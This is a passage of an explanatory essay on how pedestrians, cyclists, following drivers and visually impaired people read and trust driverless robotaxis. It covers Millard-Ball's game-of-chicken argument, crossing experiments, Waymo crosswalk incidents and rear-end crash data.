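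The lamp makes most sense at Level 3, where a police officer who sees the person behind the wheel watching a film can tell from it that the car is driving itself. It is less useful to a pedestrian, who needs to know whether the car will stop. It might also encourage over-trust. Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar display after which some pedestrians worried that people would pay less attention around a car they knew to be automated.

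### Millard-Ball's game

Another reason to hesitate before labelling automated cars is that pedestrians might take advantage of them. In 2018 Adam Millard-Ball, an American urban planning researcher, argued that these cars will avoid risk so reliably that pedestrians will be able to step in front of them with impunity. Robotaxis would then be slow in busy areas, which could put off customers but make city centres better places to walk.

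His argument is about strategy, and a small game with invented numbers illustrates it. A pedestrian and a car reach the same spot at the same time. The table shows how many seconds each one loses, counting a crash as a million seconds.

| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian 0, car 5 | Pedestrian 1,000,000, car 1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 5, car 5 | Pedestrian 5, car 0 |

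Each does best if the other gives way, and both do terribly if neither does. Game theorists call this chicken. The pedestrian should cross if

p × C < w

- p is the chance that the car keeps going.
- C is the cost of a crash, here 1,000,000 seconds.
- w is the cost of waiting, here 5 seconds.

She should therefore cross only if p is below 1 in 200,000. If one human driver in 1,000 would fail to stop, her expected loss from crossing is 1,000 seconds, so she waits. That loss falls to a tenth of a second if a robotaxi would fail to stop only once in 10 million times, so she crosses. If 40 people do this during one trip, the passenger loses more than three minutes.

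The strategy depends on an accurate estimate of p. If the true figure were 1 in 50,000, she would lose 20 seconds on average by crossing, four times as much as by waiting. Yet she would have a 98 per cent chance of stepping out 1,000 times without seeing a failure. Experience misleads pedestrians who exploit robotaxis in the same way it misleads drivers who look away from the road while using a reliable Level 2 system.

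Surveys give Millard-Ball some support. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a 2022 questionnaire by Zhao and colleagues, in which 493 people in Australia were more willing to cross in front of automated cars than human-driven ones in risky situations, and saw less risk in doing so.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested a version of the game of chicken with a real vehicle. The vehicle became more likely to slow down as it and the pedestrian approached each other, but it always kept some chance of not slowing, because pedestrians can exploit a car that is certain to yield. For safety, the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second, and the 27 participants had to take tiny steps. Pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the conflicts. This is weak evidence of who would go first on a street, because the experimenter gave the vehicle a better starting position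 whenever the pedestrian won and a worse one whenever the pedestrian lost.

The people involved in three emergency stops during the experiment said they had deliberately tested the operator who could cut the power, and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. This fits Millard-Ball's prediction on a small scale. Large and colleagues also cite field studies in which people harassed a supposedly driverless car or played with it to test its sensors.

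Most people in the hidden-driver studies did not exploit the car, even in Nottingham, where it always gave way. But many of them probably met it only once or twice, and people have to learn that the car will stop before they can exploit it.

Real robotaxis also do not always yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in one week, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post recorded more than a dozen Waymos that failed to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*, Waymo said its cars judge whether a person is about to cross or just standing around, and might not stop if cars beside them don't. Not stopping in that case could avoid leading somebody into the path of a car in the next lane. Phil Koopman, an automated vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie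 Mellon University, argued that the cars should stop conspicuously, which might encourage other drivers to stop too.

Other residents complain that the cars are too cautious. When Axios (2026) asked San Francisco readers about Waymo, one described cars that froze or overreacted at minor obstacles and caused traffic jams, apparently without anyone exploiting them.

Pedestrians have an incentive to step in front of driverless cars, and some people act on it when they are sure that a vehicle will stop, but none of this evidence shows that pedestrians in robotaxi cities have made it a habit. Researchers could find out by filming the same crosswalks for a year and comparing the gaps in traffic that people accept in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars.

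### Cyclists, other drivers and people who cannot see the car

Cyclists share the lane with a car for longer than pedestrians do, and often ride beside or behind it. They need to know whether it will overtake, turn across them or stop to let a passenger open a door. They can't see a display on the grille from those positions, which is one reason researchers recommend lights on the sides as well. Cyclists are also harder to study. Rothenbücher's team filmed them at the traffic circle but could not safely stop them for interviews.

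Drivers behind a robotaxi have to predict when it will brake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of those 48 Waymos were standing at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver should expect a car to stop, so those crashes are hard to blame on unexpected, overcautious braking. Only six were yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars also had fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than human drivers would have had, so following drivers do not seem to misjudge these cars unusually often.

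People with impaired sight may lose less than others when a car has no driver, because many could not see the driver's face anyway. They rely more on sound, and electric robotaxis are quiet. American and European rules require electric cars to make an artificial noise at low speed, but a blind pedestrian may still struggle to tell a car that has stopped for her from an empty road. Lights and symbols do not help her. A spoken message could, but if several people are waiting, she may not know which of them it is meant for. The experiments by Holländer and Kaleefathullah tested only visual signals, and the Leeds simulator had no sound.

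### Trust without a choice

When Waymo opened its service in San Antonio, Texas, in March 2026, only people with its app could ride. Everyone else still had to share the streets with its cars, and the city published advice for them in *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026). Pedestrians usually get no introduction to driverless cars, whereas drivers can read the manual and passengers can try a short trip first. Pedestrians can avoid the cars only by waiting or taking another route, and they bear some of the risk without getting a ride.

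Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a car's light may be meant for somebody else. But children, tourists and people who have never heard of the service also cross the road, so a display that is safe only for trained users is unsuitable for a public street. A car that brakes early and stops well back gives everyone who can see it a familiar signal, which pedestrians can check without knowing who or what is driving.

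A pedestrian's legal right to cross doesn't depend on whether she trusts the car. Fowler argued that California law required the Waymos to stop for him at the crosswalk, whatever their software predicted he would do. If pedestrians learn to wait because robotaxis often drive past, their trust may be well calibrated, but they will have given up their right of way to a service they never chose to use.
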